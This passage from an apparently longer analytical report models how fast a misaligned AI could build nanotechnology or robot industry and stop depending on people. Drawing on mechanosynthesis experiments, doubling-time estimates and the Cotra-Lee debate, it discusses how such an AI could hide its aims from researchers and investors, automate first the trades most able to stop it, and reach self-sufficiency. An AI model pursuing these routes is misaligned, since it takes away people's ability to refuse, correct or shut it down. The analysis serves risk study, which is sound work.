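If the results hold up, they answer Moriarty's 2005 complaint for silicon, though not for diamond, which he had asked about. They also suggest that Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem depends on the tool's design. The tool released its carbon in the great majority of attempts, and changing one atom and the legs made it do a different job. Biostasis describes the experiments as substantial support for Drexler on this point. Its readers have an interest in that conclusion, since reviving a frozen body would take machines of this sort, but the success counts support it for these few reactions.

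The "fat fingers" problem is not fully solved. The success rate fell to 84 per cent when the team worked right beside a chain it had already built, and the same wrong product appeared more than once. Cowie and colleagues suspect that either the tool or the new chain bonded to the neighbouring chain. Atoms inside a solid object have neighbours on all sides, so crowding could get worse as the structures grow.

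The results also bear on whether an AI could design such tools without experiments. Cowie and colleagues estimated the strengths of the two bonds that compete when the tool pulls away. By their estimate, the bond they wanted to break was about 1 per cent stronger than the other, which suggested that the carbon would leave with the tool about half the time. A simulation of the whole movement gave the right result. So better calculation helps, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it took a few hundred trials to show which calculation to believe.

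titotal's guess of 60 years was for the whole technology, so placing carbon pairs doesn't refute it. It does remove one of the reasons for it, less than three years after the review appeared. The review had called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" when a company with dozens of scientists was working on a close relative of it. The specialists who spoke to Open Philanthropy had thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous abilities, unless the work was part of a secret project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. CBN did nothing dangerous, and its patents were public, but a careful outsider still missed it.

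Most of the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan has not been carried out. CBN's structures are about one layer thick, but Drexler's factory needs three-dimensional gears and arms. Each tool can make only one placement before the researchers move to another molecule, while a factory would have to reload its tools. The operations happen one at a time, and nothing has copied itself.

In a comment on gene-h's 2026 post *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, someone using the name of Jeremy Barton, one of the paper's authors, wrote that the question of whether it can be done was settled and that the next question was scale: "We need LOTS of manipulators." He suggested that cruder manipulators made of protein or DNA might build the better ones, which is close to the route Drexler prefers and Yudkowsky's scenario follows. Another reader thought any practical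 use was more than a decade away.

### How long one tool would take

A cube a thousandth of a millimetre on each side, about the size of a bacterium, contains roughly 100 billion atoms. A tool that places two atoms at a time would need 50 billion placements to build it. At ten minutes per placement, which would be fast for a procedure that involves a new image after every try, the work would take about 950,000 years.

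| Time per placement | Time for one tool to finish |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes | about 950,000 years |
| One second | about 1,600 years |
| A millionth of a second (Drexler's figure) | about 14 hours |

At the error rate in the May 2026 paper's 351 attempts, about 3.4 billion placements would also go wrong, and the tool would have to find and repair them.

About 950,000 of these tools could finish the object in a year. Drexler proposes to get enough machines by having them copy themselves, and 20 doublings would turn one machine into a million. But if each machine contains as many atoms as a bacterium, a machine that places one atom every ten minutes would need 950,000 years to make its first copy. Copying therefore helps very little until the machines are fast. Even at a million operations a second, finishing Drexler's one-kilogram object in his 10,000 seconds would take about 2.5 quadrillion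 devices.

This arithmetic is a poor guide to how hard the process would be to speed up. Most of the ten minutes would be spent taking images and edging closer, and an AI that could predict the right depth might skip nearly all of that. Going from one second to a millionth of a second would be harder, because somebody would first have to build moving parts far smaller and faster than those of a laboratory microscope.

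### An AI that has to use human-run microscopes

An AI could start with something smaller than a bacterium. Suppose the smallest arm that could help build the next one has a million atoms. At ten minutes per atom, one microscope would need about 19 years to build it. A hundred microscopes, each making one part, could do it in about ten weeks if someone knew how to join the parts, but nobody yet does. If each microscope kept five people busy, the AI would depend on 500 trained staff.

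The papers give a fair idea of the staff's work. At CBN, chemists make the tool molecules. Technicians etch the silicon chips, heat them to 1,200°C in a vacuum and evaporate the molecules onto a second surface. They then move the chip and the surface into the microscope, which they keep cold with liquid helium. The two must lie almost parallel, and correcting the angle with spacers is slow. Barrera and colleagues don't know why only some of the molecules give good images of a hydrogen-covered chip, or why a molecule sometimes "breaks". An AI would have to learn from the staff, or from its own trials, how to handle these problems.

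Some of the delays are easier to remove. Before it had the chips, the team tried to shape its probes inside the microscope, and a usable one took from a few hours to a month. Now five minutes of heating is enough, and the same chip survives at least a dozen heatings. A superintelligence would look for many more ways to save time, and could run the microscopes day and night. It would still have to wait for people to make the new hardware, much as GPT-5 had to wait for Ginkgo's staff.

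The pace so far is weak evidence about how long this would take a superintelligence. More than twenty years passed between the start of the Nanofactory Collaboration and the first carbon pair, but for much of that time only a few people worked on the problem, with little money and hardly any experiments. An AI that began today would also have a working method to start from, with published temperatures, voltages and timings.

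titotal thought that people would stand a very good chance of detecting and stopping an AI that tried to develop this technology, because it would need deliveries, samples and repairs, or else an automated laboratory that someone would first have to build. The need for people is real, but they may have no wish to refuse. CBN's scientists have spent years trying to build exactly what the AI would want, and would probably be delighted with a program that designed better tools for them. The May 2026 paper has 47 authors. If they learned that their AI was misaligned and stopped work, they could set it back by however long it took to train another team. If they learned nothing, each success would look like their own, up to the day when one of the machines could build the next without a microscope.

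## Factories that build more factories

An AI that could not wait for molecular machines might grow using existing technology. Together, factories, mines and power stations can make nearly everything that goes into new ones. They can't make workers, which limits how fast industry can expand. If robots could do the workers' jobs, industry could produce its own workforce, and each new factory could help build the next. Researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. Its speed depends on the robot doubling time, which is how long robots and the factories that produce them take to double their own number.

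This route doesn't require a discovery as uncertain as atomically precise manufacturing. But it takes years and starts in an economy where people do most of the varied physical work, so people would have more chances to refuse.

### Human hands first

In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, divided an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones or other sensors, much as Cotra imagines, and coordinates large projects. In the second, robots gradually take over the physical work, until robot factories can build more robot factories without human help. In the third, nanotechnology replaces machines of ordinary size with very small ones.

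AI could start directing human manual workers soon after it masters office work, because this requires hardly any new machinery. Davidson and Hadshar guess that good advice would make manual workers about twice as productive and that better management would make firms about three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might also double the number of people doing manual work. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

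All of that output would depend on human workers, so a general strike would stop it. At this point an AI would want more people in mines and factories than work there now, but it could more easily do without any one of them. If advice and management together raise output per worker sixfold, five out of six of today's manual workers could refuse without reducing output below today's level, provided the rest included enough people from every trade. Quiet resistance would also be harder, because the sensors that help willing workers would show the AI who was stalling.

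The estimate of a tenfold gain may be too high, because it relies on office workers agreeing to change jobs. A redundant accountant may prefer claiming unemployment benefit to working on a building site.

As robots improve, people keep only the tasks they still do more cost-effectively than robots, and eventually none. Davidson and Hadshar picture many factories full of different machines, each making parts for other machines, that can together reproduce the whole collection, rather than a single robot that copies itself. An AI would depend on people until that collection was complete.

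### How long a doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robot doubling time in two ways. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI that can control robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies.

One is to compare what factories own with what they produce. A factory worth $1 billion that turns out $1 billion of new machinery a year could, in principle, reproduce itself in a year. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives

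doubling time ≈ capital / yearly output = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Forethought gives both sums in billions, but they must be trillions, which leaves the ratio unchanged. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by the researcher Damon Binder, puts all the fixed assets in the US at roughly $50 trillion. If Forethought's sums were in billions, manufacturers would own only about a ten-thousandth of those assets, which is implausible.

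The two-year figure assumes that new machines stand idle until the whole set is ready. If each went to work as soon as it was finished, the same calculation would give about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar also consider that complex factories often take more than a year to build, and that the calculation leaves out wages, which account for very roughly half the cost of producing machinery. But robots can work all night, and very capable AI managers might raise productivity two- to fourfold. After these adjustments, their estimate is about a year or less.

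Davidson and Hadshar also estimate the doubling time from how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and repay a price of $100,000 in five months. That price covers only a small share of the cost of the robot's factory, because the owner spreads the cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every five months, they would need new factories far sooner, and builders would have to finish those factories in weeks. These problems ease only when the doubling time reaches about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then reduce it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay may be half the cost of a robot.

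The speed at which robots repay their cost is an imperfect measure of how fast they can multiply. A robot earns a human wage only while robots are scarce. Once tens of millions compete for the same jobs, the $240,000 will fall, though each robot can still build as much as before. Investors could also pay for new robots long before the old ones have earned enough to buy them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore treats the repayment rate as a soft lower bound on growth, at least until the market is saturated.

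Davidson and Hadshar trust the factory comparison more. They are also less definite than "about a year" suggests, since one appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "on the order of a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

### An economy in 402 industries

The factory comparison has an obvious weakness because manufacturers make biscuits as well as lathes, and a biscuit factory can't help build a steelworks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids this problem by tracking what each industry needs from the others. Binder has a doctorate in physics and works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

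Binder uses a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An input-output table records, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Binder took the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries (398 in his technical posts), and replaced all human labour with robots and computer chips. He kept every other production method unchanged and calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

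An economy with one industry shows the principle. Suppose that producing $1 of machinery a year requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, uses up 40 cents' worth of materials and wears out 10 cents' worth of equipment. The other 50 cents can become new equipment. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 per cent a year, and doubles in about 13 months. For many industries, the same condition is

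*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists what each industry produces, *A* gives the materials the industries use up, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment the industries need. The answer is the largest growth rate *g* that some mix of industries can sustain. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

The results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* slow down as Binder adds realistic costs:

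| Costs included | Doubling time, factories keep present hours | Doubling time, factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus robots and chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |

So the economy doubles in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output and machines reinvested the rest, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building more factories makes little sense without people to work in them.

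Binder also writes that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting growth. But his own technical figures show the tenfold cost lengthening the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if factories keep their present hours. That is still extremely fast by historical standards, but it would give people nearly twice as long to act.

The yearly doubling applies to an economy already built for growth, and no such economy exists. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of US output, but about 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Someone would first have to make the machines that make machines, and Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity would take about four years to double, because power stations are expensive and the country already has so many of them, and about two more years to double again. In the short run, investors would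 bid up the price of machine tools and building labour, and more people might go to work in factories. Industry would therefore badly need human workers for the first few years of the explosion.

Binder calculates what is physically achievable if a planner directs investment optimally. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want to buy so much, since nobody needs a new car every other day. This doubt is reasonable for an economy that serves human customers, but it matters little if a misaligned AI wants the factories for itself. Such an AI would still have to obtain the investment without revealing why it wanted it.

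### From 50,000 robots to 50 million

Going from 50,000 robots to 50 million is a thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). That would take about ten years if the number of robots doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

The doubling time would probably shrink along the way, because manufacturers usually get cheaper at making something as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between 1 and 2.5 for hardware industries and up to ten for some chemicals. For robots it is one, but that comes from an investment firm that doesn't publish its raw data. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Applied to the example, this gives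 a wide range:

| Robot doubling time | Time from 50,000 to 50 million |
|---|---|
| Always one year | 10 years |
| One year at first, halving after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| One year at first, halving after every doubling | 2 years |
| Always three months | 2.5 years |

The real starting number is now somewhat higher than 50,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that about 16,000 humanoid robots went into use that year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), citing Counterpoint's latest count, reports that manufacturers shipped over 38,000 more in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the two-year total will be about 70,000.

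Other counts are much higher. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 in the first half of the year. Counterpoint's worldwide figure for the same period was just over 22,000. The two counts may be based on different definitions of "humanoid". The disagreement matters little here, because starting with twice as many robots saves only one doubling. Reaching 50 million takes about nine and a half doublings from 70,000, and eight and a half from 140,000.

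The robots' abilities matter more. Only 13 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehouses and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). More than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data. If the same 13 per cent applied to all 70,000, about 9,000 would work in factories, and even those can't do everything a factory worker does. Reaching 50 million from 9,000 would take more than twelve doublings.

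It may also be a mistake to count humanoids rather than other robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Binder points out that industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement at great expense. A capable AI could make many of them far more useful without new hardware. Most of the workforce in Binder's automated economy consists of such arms, along with self-driving cranes and excavators.

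Shipments of humanoids nearly quadrupled in a year, doubling about every six months. This is faster than Binder's whole economy, but people built those robots and the factories that made them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of growth from growth in which robots make robots. Robots could outnumber people while humans still ran the production lines, or production could become fully automatic while there were still few robots. The second case would end an AI's dependence on people much sooner. A strike could threaten an AI that owned 50 million robots if only people could make their spare parts, but not one whose 500,000 robots could make and maintain each other. Tesla and Figure AI both plan to use robots on the lines that make their robots, according to Counterpoint Research, but this is still far from running those lines without people.

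### Gears, chips and permits

All these timetables start once AI can do physical work as well as people can, and critics question both that date and the growth afterwards. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The gap follows from assuming that physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as mental work, and that computing power grows by only about 22 per cent a year. The example shows how long people could keep the physical jobs if robots were that hard to control, but it gives no independent reason to believe that they are.

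Lee thinks AI that needs no people is probably fifty years away, but he is surprisingly close to Binder on the growth itself. In his debate with Cotra, he suggests it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. If industry started with 50,000 robots, the number would have to double every 11 months to reach 100 million in ten years, or every 17 months to reach a billion in twenty. Most of the difference between fifty years and ten must therefore come from the wait for the prototype. A superintelligence might shorten that wait considerably, since much of what today's robots lack is good control.

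Supply chains are a more immediate obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* considers converting car factories to make robots, as car companies switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. The industry makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that weight went into 80-kilogram robots instead, the factories could make about 840 million robots a year. But a typical humanoid also needs 20 to 40 reducers, sets of precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present output of reducers is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody used them for anything else.

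Denain and Rivière don't expect that limit to last. Making reducers takes precision but no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Much of the delay would come from building new factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. These forecasts assume that human managers run the expansion and that robots don't yet help build robots, so a superintelligence could presumably do better.

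The staffing figures give less reason to rely on refusal. To make 10 million humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière estimate that companies would need about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of these jobs need no advanced skills, so companies could train people while the factories were being built. Each person running the factories would produce 80 to 250 robots a year. If each robot could do one person's job, anyone who stayed at work for a year would help to replace at least 80 other people. The suppliers of parts, metal and electricity would need many more workers than the factories, but most of those workers already make the same things for other customers.

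Chip production may be harder to expand than gear production. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that making the most advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, but that it probably wouldn't prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips account for a small part of the equipment in an automated economy, and that a bigger chip industry could make up for slow construction, though he had not studied the question in detail. His answer works if spending more can speed up expansion. But an industry's share of spending doesn't measure how much other industries depend on it. For example, humanoid robots can't walk without reducers, even though reducers cost little compared with all the world's machinery.

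Delays also weaken the effect of learning. In a simplified model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, let *k* be the growth rate if new equipment worked immediately, and *T* the delay before it does. The actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *k* × e^(−*gT*).

Suppose the doubling time without delay is one year, and robots and factories become eight times cheaper to make. Without the delay, the doubling time should fall to six weeks. With a six-month delay, it falls from about 16 months to only about four, because concrete still has to set and somebody still has to install the machines. Doubling times of days would require robots and factories that are quicker to build as well as cheaper.

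Permits cause delays that people control directly. Binder's fastest estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is a doubling every four to eight months with redesigned production methods, and he assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely. He also leaves out the queues for turbines and transformers, because a backlog of orders doesn't measure how quickly a factory can make them. Both choices make sense in a calculation of what is physically possible. In practice, officials can refuse to cooperate by withholding permits, and governments can do so by banning robots from building sites. 80,000 Hours thinks that a massive public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs, and that institutions might insist on robots that are safer than people.

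Binder expects regulation to slow deployment but not to stop it. If one US state kept the robots out, investors would build in a neighboring one, and if the US gave them up, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base. As with the applicants on RentAHuman, one government's refusal would achieve little while another was willing. But there are far fewer governments than applicants, and they can negotiate with each other. Binder's argument would also be weaker if governments learned that the AI running the factories was misaligned, because they would then have a much stronger reason to reach an agreement.

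### One task in twenty

Robots might fail to learn a few jobs, but Binder argues that this would barely slow an industrial explosion. If people still had to handle one task in 20, workers who had lost other jobs could move to those tasks. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of people, and by then someone would probably have automated the rest.

A model of automation by the economists Jones and Tonetti explains both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Every task in the model is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. For example, a car factory with unlimited engines but no brakes produces no cars. Binder's 20-fold growth is possible because people can do 20 times as much of the remaining work, which is still essential.

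Binder was thinking about tasks that machines can't do, not about people who won't do them. To test his argument against refusal, let *h* be the share of today's workforce whose tasks machines can't take over, and *w* the share of all workers who are both able and willing to do those tasks. If every product needs a fixed amount of this human work, then

maximum output / today's output = *w* / *h*.

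With *h* at 5 per cent, the results are as follows:

| Workers able and willing to do the remaining tasks | Maximum output compared with today's |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 times |
| 50% | 10 times |
| 20% | 4 times |
| 5% | The same |
| 1% | One-fifth |
| None | Nothing |

If almost anyone can do the tasks, the argument holds even if most workers refuse. In a country of 100 million workers, industry could still quadruple if 80 million refused, and output would fall below today's level only if more than 95 million did. Even one-fifth of today's output might be enough for an AI that supplied only the people who still worked for it. Most of the 100 million would also have lost their previous jobs to machines, and many would badly need the wages. Binder himself warns that full automation could make every state like a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because the money comes from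 oil.

The result changes if the remaining tasks require specialists. Suppose the 5 per cent consists of 50 trades with 100,000 people each, that industry can't run without any one of them, and that each takes three years to learn. Any one trade could then halt production by refusing to work, even with only 0.1 per cent of the workforce. The other 99.9 million people couldn't replace its members until some of them had finished training. Binder's argument depends on workers being able to move freely into the remaining jobs, so it fails here until replacements are trained or the AI automates that trade.

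The damage from such a strike would depend on the trade. Workers who keep the electricity on could stop the factories the same day. If the strikers only install new equipment, existing factories would keep running. In the one-industry example, an eighth of the equipment wears out each year, so an AI that couldn't replace any of it for three years would still have about two-thirds left when the new workers were ready. It would lose three years of growth but would probably survive.

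Refusal would also have to come early. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings. That is just over four years at one doubling a year, about seven if people consume half of the output, and one and a half to three at Binder's fastest estimate, plus the slow years at the beginning. Throughout that time, the AI would have strong reason to automate the trades most able to stop it first.

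## How many people an AI population needs

Workers whose trade is essential to every factory can halt production only until their work is automated. Once no such trade is left, the AIs are self-sufficient, meaning that they could survive and multiply if every human died. In January 2026, Cotra described what this would involve. At first, the AIs might make their software more efficient so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those efficiency gains ran out, they would need more hardware.

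They would have to keep a few kinds of work going, some of which can go undone much longer than others. The times below are rough estimates.

| Work | What it includes | If it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Running and repairing power stations and the grid | Data centres fail within days |
| Buildings and servers | Cooling, wiring, replacing broken parts | More servers fail each month |
| Robots | Spare parts, robots that repair other robots | Repairs of every other kind stop within weeks or months |
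| Chips | Mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching circuits | The population can't grow, and shrinks over the years |
| New technology | Replacing scarce materials, coping with pollution or solar storms | Growth eventually ends |

An AI could have every ability on this list and still not be self-sufficient if people had not handed over the machines. If the power stations still depended on human maintenance when everyone died, even very capable AIs might not manage to build robots before the grid failed. People can postpone self-sufficiency by keeping some of the work for themselves. Cotra doubts they will keep it for long. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate as fast as they can, and thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. Such a short delay seems more plausible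 for firms that design chips than for mines and electricity grids, which governments already regulate heavily.

### Forecasts decades apart

In a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with a less than 10 per cent chance that it would happen within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never would.

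Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive skills within ten years, so the two disagree mainly about bodies, repairs and practical know-how. They also disagree about how soon a superintelligence could invent a way around all three.

### Robot hands

Lee thinks the humanoid robots now on sale handle objects much worse than people do. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up something fragile is hard because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. A human hand does this with a great many touch sensors and very fine movements.

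The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the same case in more detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Most industrial robot hands are still either suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and durable enough for real industrial use. He also thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and Figure train their robots largely on video of people at work, which captures how hands move but not what they feel. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but his point about touch is specific enough for others to test.

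Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use mainly because they have bad brains. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that driverless cars don't see as well as people do but make up for it with radar and laser sensors, and that a robot's hand might similarly combine crude pressure sensors with infrared. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which is some evidence that better control can compensate for poor hardware. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if somebody fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

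If Cotra is right that poor control is the problem, a superintelligence would benefit much more, because better software could make every robot already in use far more capable almost overnight. If the robots' hands are the problem, the AI would have to design new ones and wait for factories to make them, and people would run many of those factories for the first few years.

### Repairs

Lee's second doubt is about how long robots last. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down.

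Reports from Chinese warehouses and factories suggest he is right about present hardware. Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, quotes a research manager at the warehouse robotics firm Geek+, who said a robot there makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day and hands from leading manufacturers last only 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. At that rate a hand wears out in one to two months. Another company found that some hands broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. The hands' manufacturer, Inspire Robots, called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million grasps in tests with a load. Two-fingered grippers hardly wear out, but they can't pick up everything in a warehouse with a million kinds of product, so Geek+ settled on three fingers.

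Mass production has not solved the problem yet. Tesla increased its output of humanoid robots about tenfold within months in 2026 but still had trouble with the hands, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is lowering the price of hands, but that nobody has yet shown they can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

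A cost that would ruin a business may matter less to an AI that wants to survive. A million warehouse robots with two such hands each would use up 12 to 24 million hands a year, while Inspire shipped just over 10,000 in 2025. Replacing that many hands would be far too expensive for a warehouse, but if a person took 15 minutes to fit each one, about 1,700 to 3,300 full-time workers could fit them all. Poor durability would force an AI to build enormous hand factories, but it would make the AI depend on a large human workforce only if those factories needed one.

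The factories are also concentrated in China, whose companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). For now, an AI that relied on humanoids outside China would need Chinese workers' labour and the Chinese government's permission to replace the robots.

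### The last 1 per cent of a job

Lee expects most automation to stop just short of replacing people. For most tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90 per cent of the work, as long as someone puts the box of parts beside it. Companies would automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand the arrangement. People and robots could complement each other this way for a long time.

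A small remainder can also take a long time to remove. According to Lee, Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of driving situations correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. Factory robots now seem to be at a similar stage. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a Chinese company reports that its robots succeed 97 per cent of the time at separating pieces of fabric, for one type of product and one type of cloth. At that rate, a plant that separated 10,000 pieces a day would need somebody to deal with 300 failures a day.

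Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over the remaining tasks together, much as language models did with office work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods. Developers then automated coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training single models on a very broad range of text. She expects training on a broad range of physical tasks to have the same effect. But robots have nothing like the internet's supply of text to learn from, which weakens the comparison, and Brooks argues that the most important data, about touch, hardly exist.

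Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him that he was wrong. Cotra says she would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years. Shipments have since risen quickly, as the last section described, but *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) argues that the test is now whether the machines work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth building, rather than whether companies can build them at scale. Lee would also want to see cost and ease of repair improve, so the shipments alone don't settle the matter.

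### Know-how in chip plants

Tacit knowledge is know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

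The blogger dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, supports this by comparing the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung. Both buy the same lithography machines, but dnhkng puts TSMC's yield (the share of chips that work) at over 90 per cent for one recent generation and Samsung's at around 50. American engineers hired for TSMC's plant in Arizona spent 12 to 18 months training in Taiwan. dnhkng concludes that a superintelligence would depend on cooperative people for at least 10 to 20 years, because surveillance cannot reveal why an experienced engineer feels something is wrong with a batch.

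The yields are weaker evidence than they look. Chipmakers keep them secret, so outsiders can only estimate them, and the two firms used different transistor designs in that generation. A low yield is also mainly a commercial problem. An AI with Samsung's 50 per cent yield would have to process 1.8 times as many wafers as one with TSMC's 90 per cent to get the same number of working chips. That would be a serious handicap if it had a competitor, which an AI that controlled the only plants would not.

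Cotra argues that the knowledge might not protect people. Companies may already have trained AI systems on these tasks, because automating them would be profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders how much a chipmaker would gain from automation, since he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and the remaining people fix things when they break. Cotra and Collier reply that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained staff is one thing holding back new plants in America.

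Chip engineers could use their know-how as a barrier only if they withheld it before an AI learned it. An engineer who walks out after a system has recorded her every adjustment for five years withholds much less than one who leaves before the recording starts. Few workers seem to be holding back so far. Tesla employees, for example, wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up, according to a press report that Brooks cites, and the company trains its robots on the recordings.

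A long strike in the chip plants would also leave the AI's existing chips running. If a tenth of the chips still working failed each year and nobody made any more, about 35 per cent would still work after ten years. The AI could survive on those for a long time, so chip engineers have far more power over its growth than over its survival.

### Living machines

Lee thinks self-sufficient AI might never arrive, partly because robots might never match some abilities of the human body. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, he says, but nobody knows how to build a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, no factory can make a steel finger that heals when cut, as a human finger does.

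Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion from biology. If living material is better at growing and repairing itself, an AI might skip humanoids and develop something semi-biological. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory research by people and robots until it produces small machines that copy themselves. Lee's main doubt is that this might take decades.

If robots replaced workers, the number of people needed would fall gradually, over years in which everyone could see it happening. A biological route might need only some laboratories and the people who already run the power grid, and if it worked, it might then need no people at all. The arguments over ordered proteins and atomically precise manufacturing apply here too, and they leave the speed of such research very uncertain.

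### Counting the people

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, and Lee agrees, though neither claims to have counted. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production, recording what people and machines do at each step, and then to track how many humans could die without affecting the AIs.

Such a map would have to separate several numbers that are easy to confuse. The tens of millions include miners, grid engineers and lorry drivers who mostly serve other customers, and far fewer people might be enough if they worked only for the AI. Keeping existing data centres running takes fewer people than building more of them. The number of people needed also grows with the AI population, but not in proportion. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million AI workers. Ten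 times as many would need many more chips and power stations, but not ten times as many grid repair crews.

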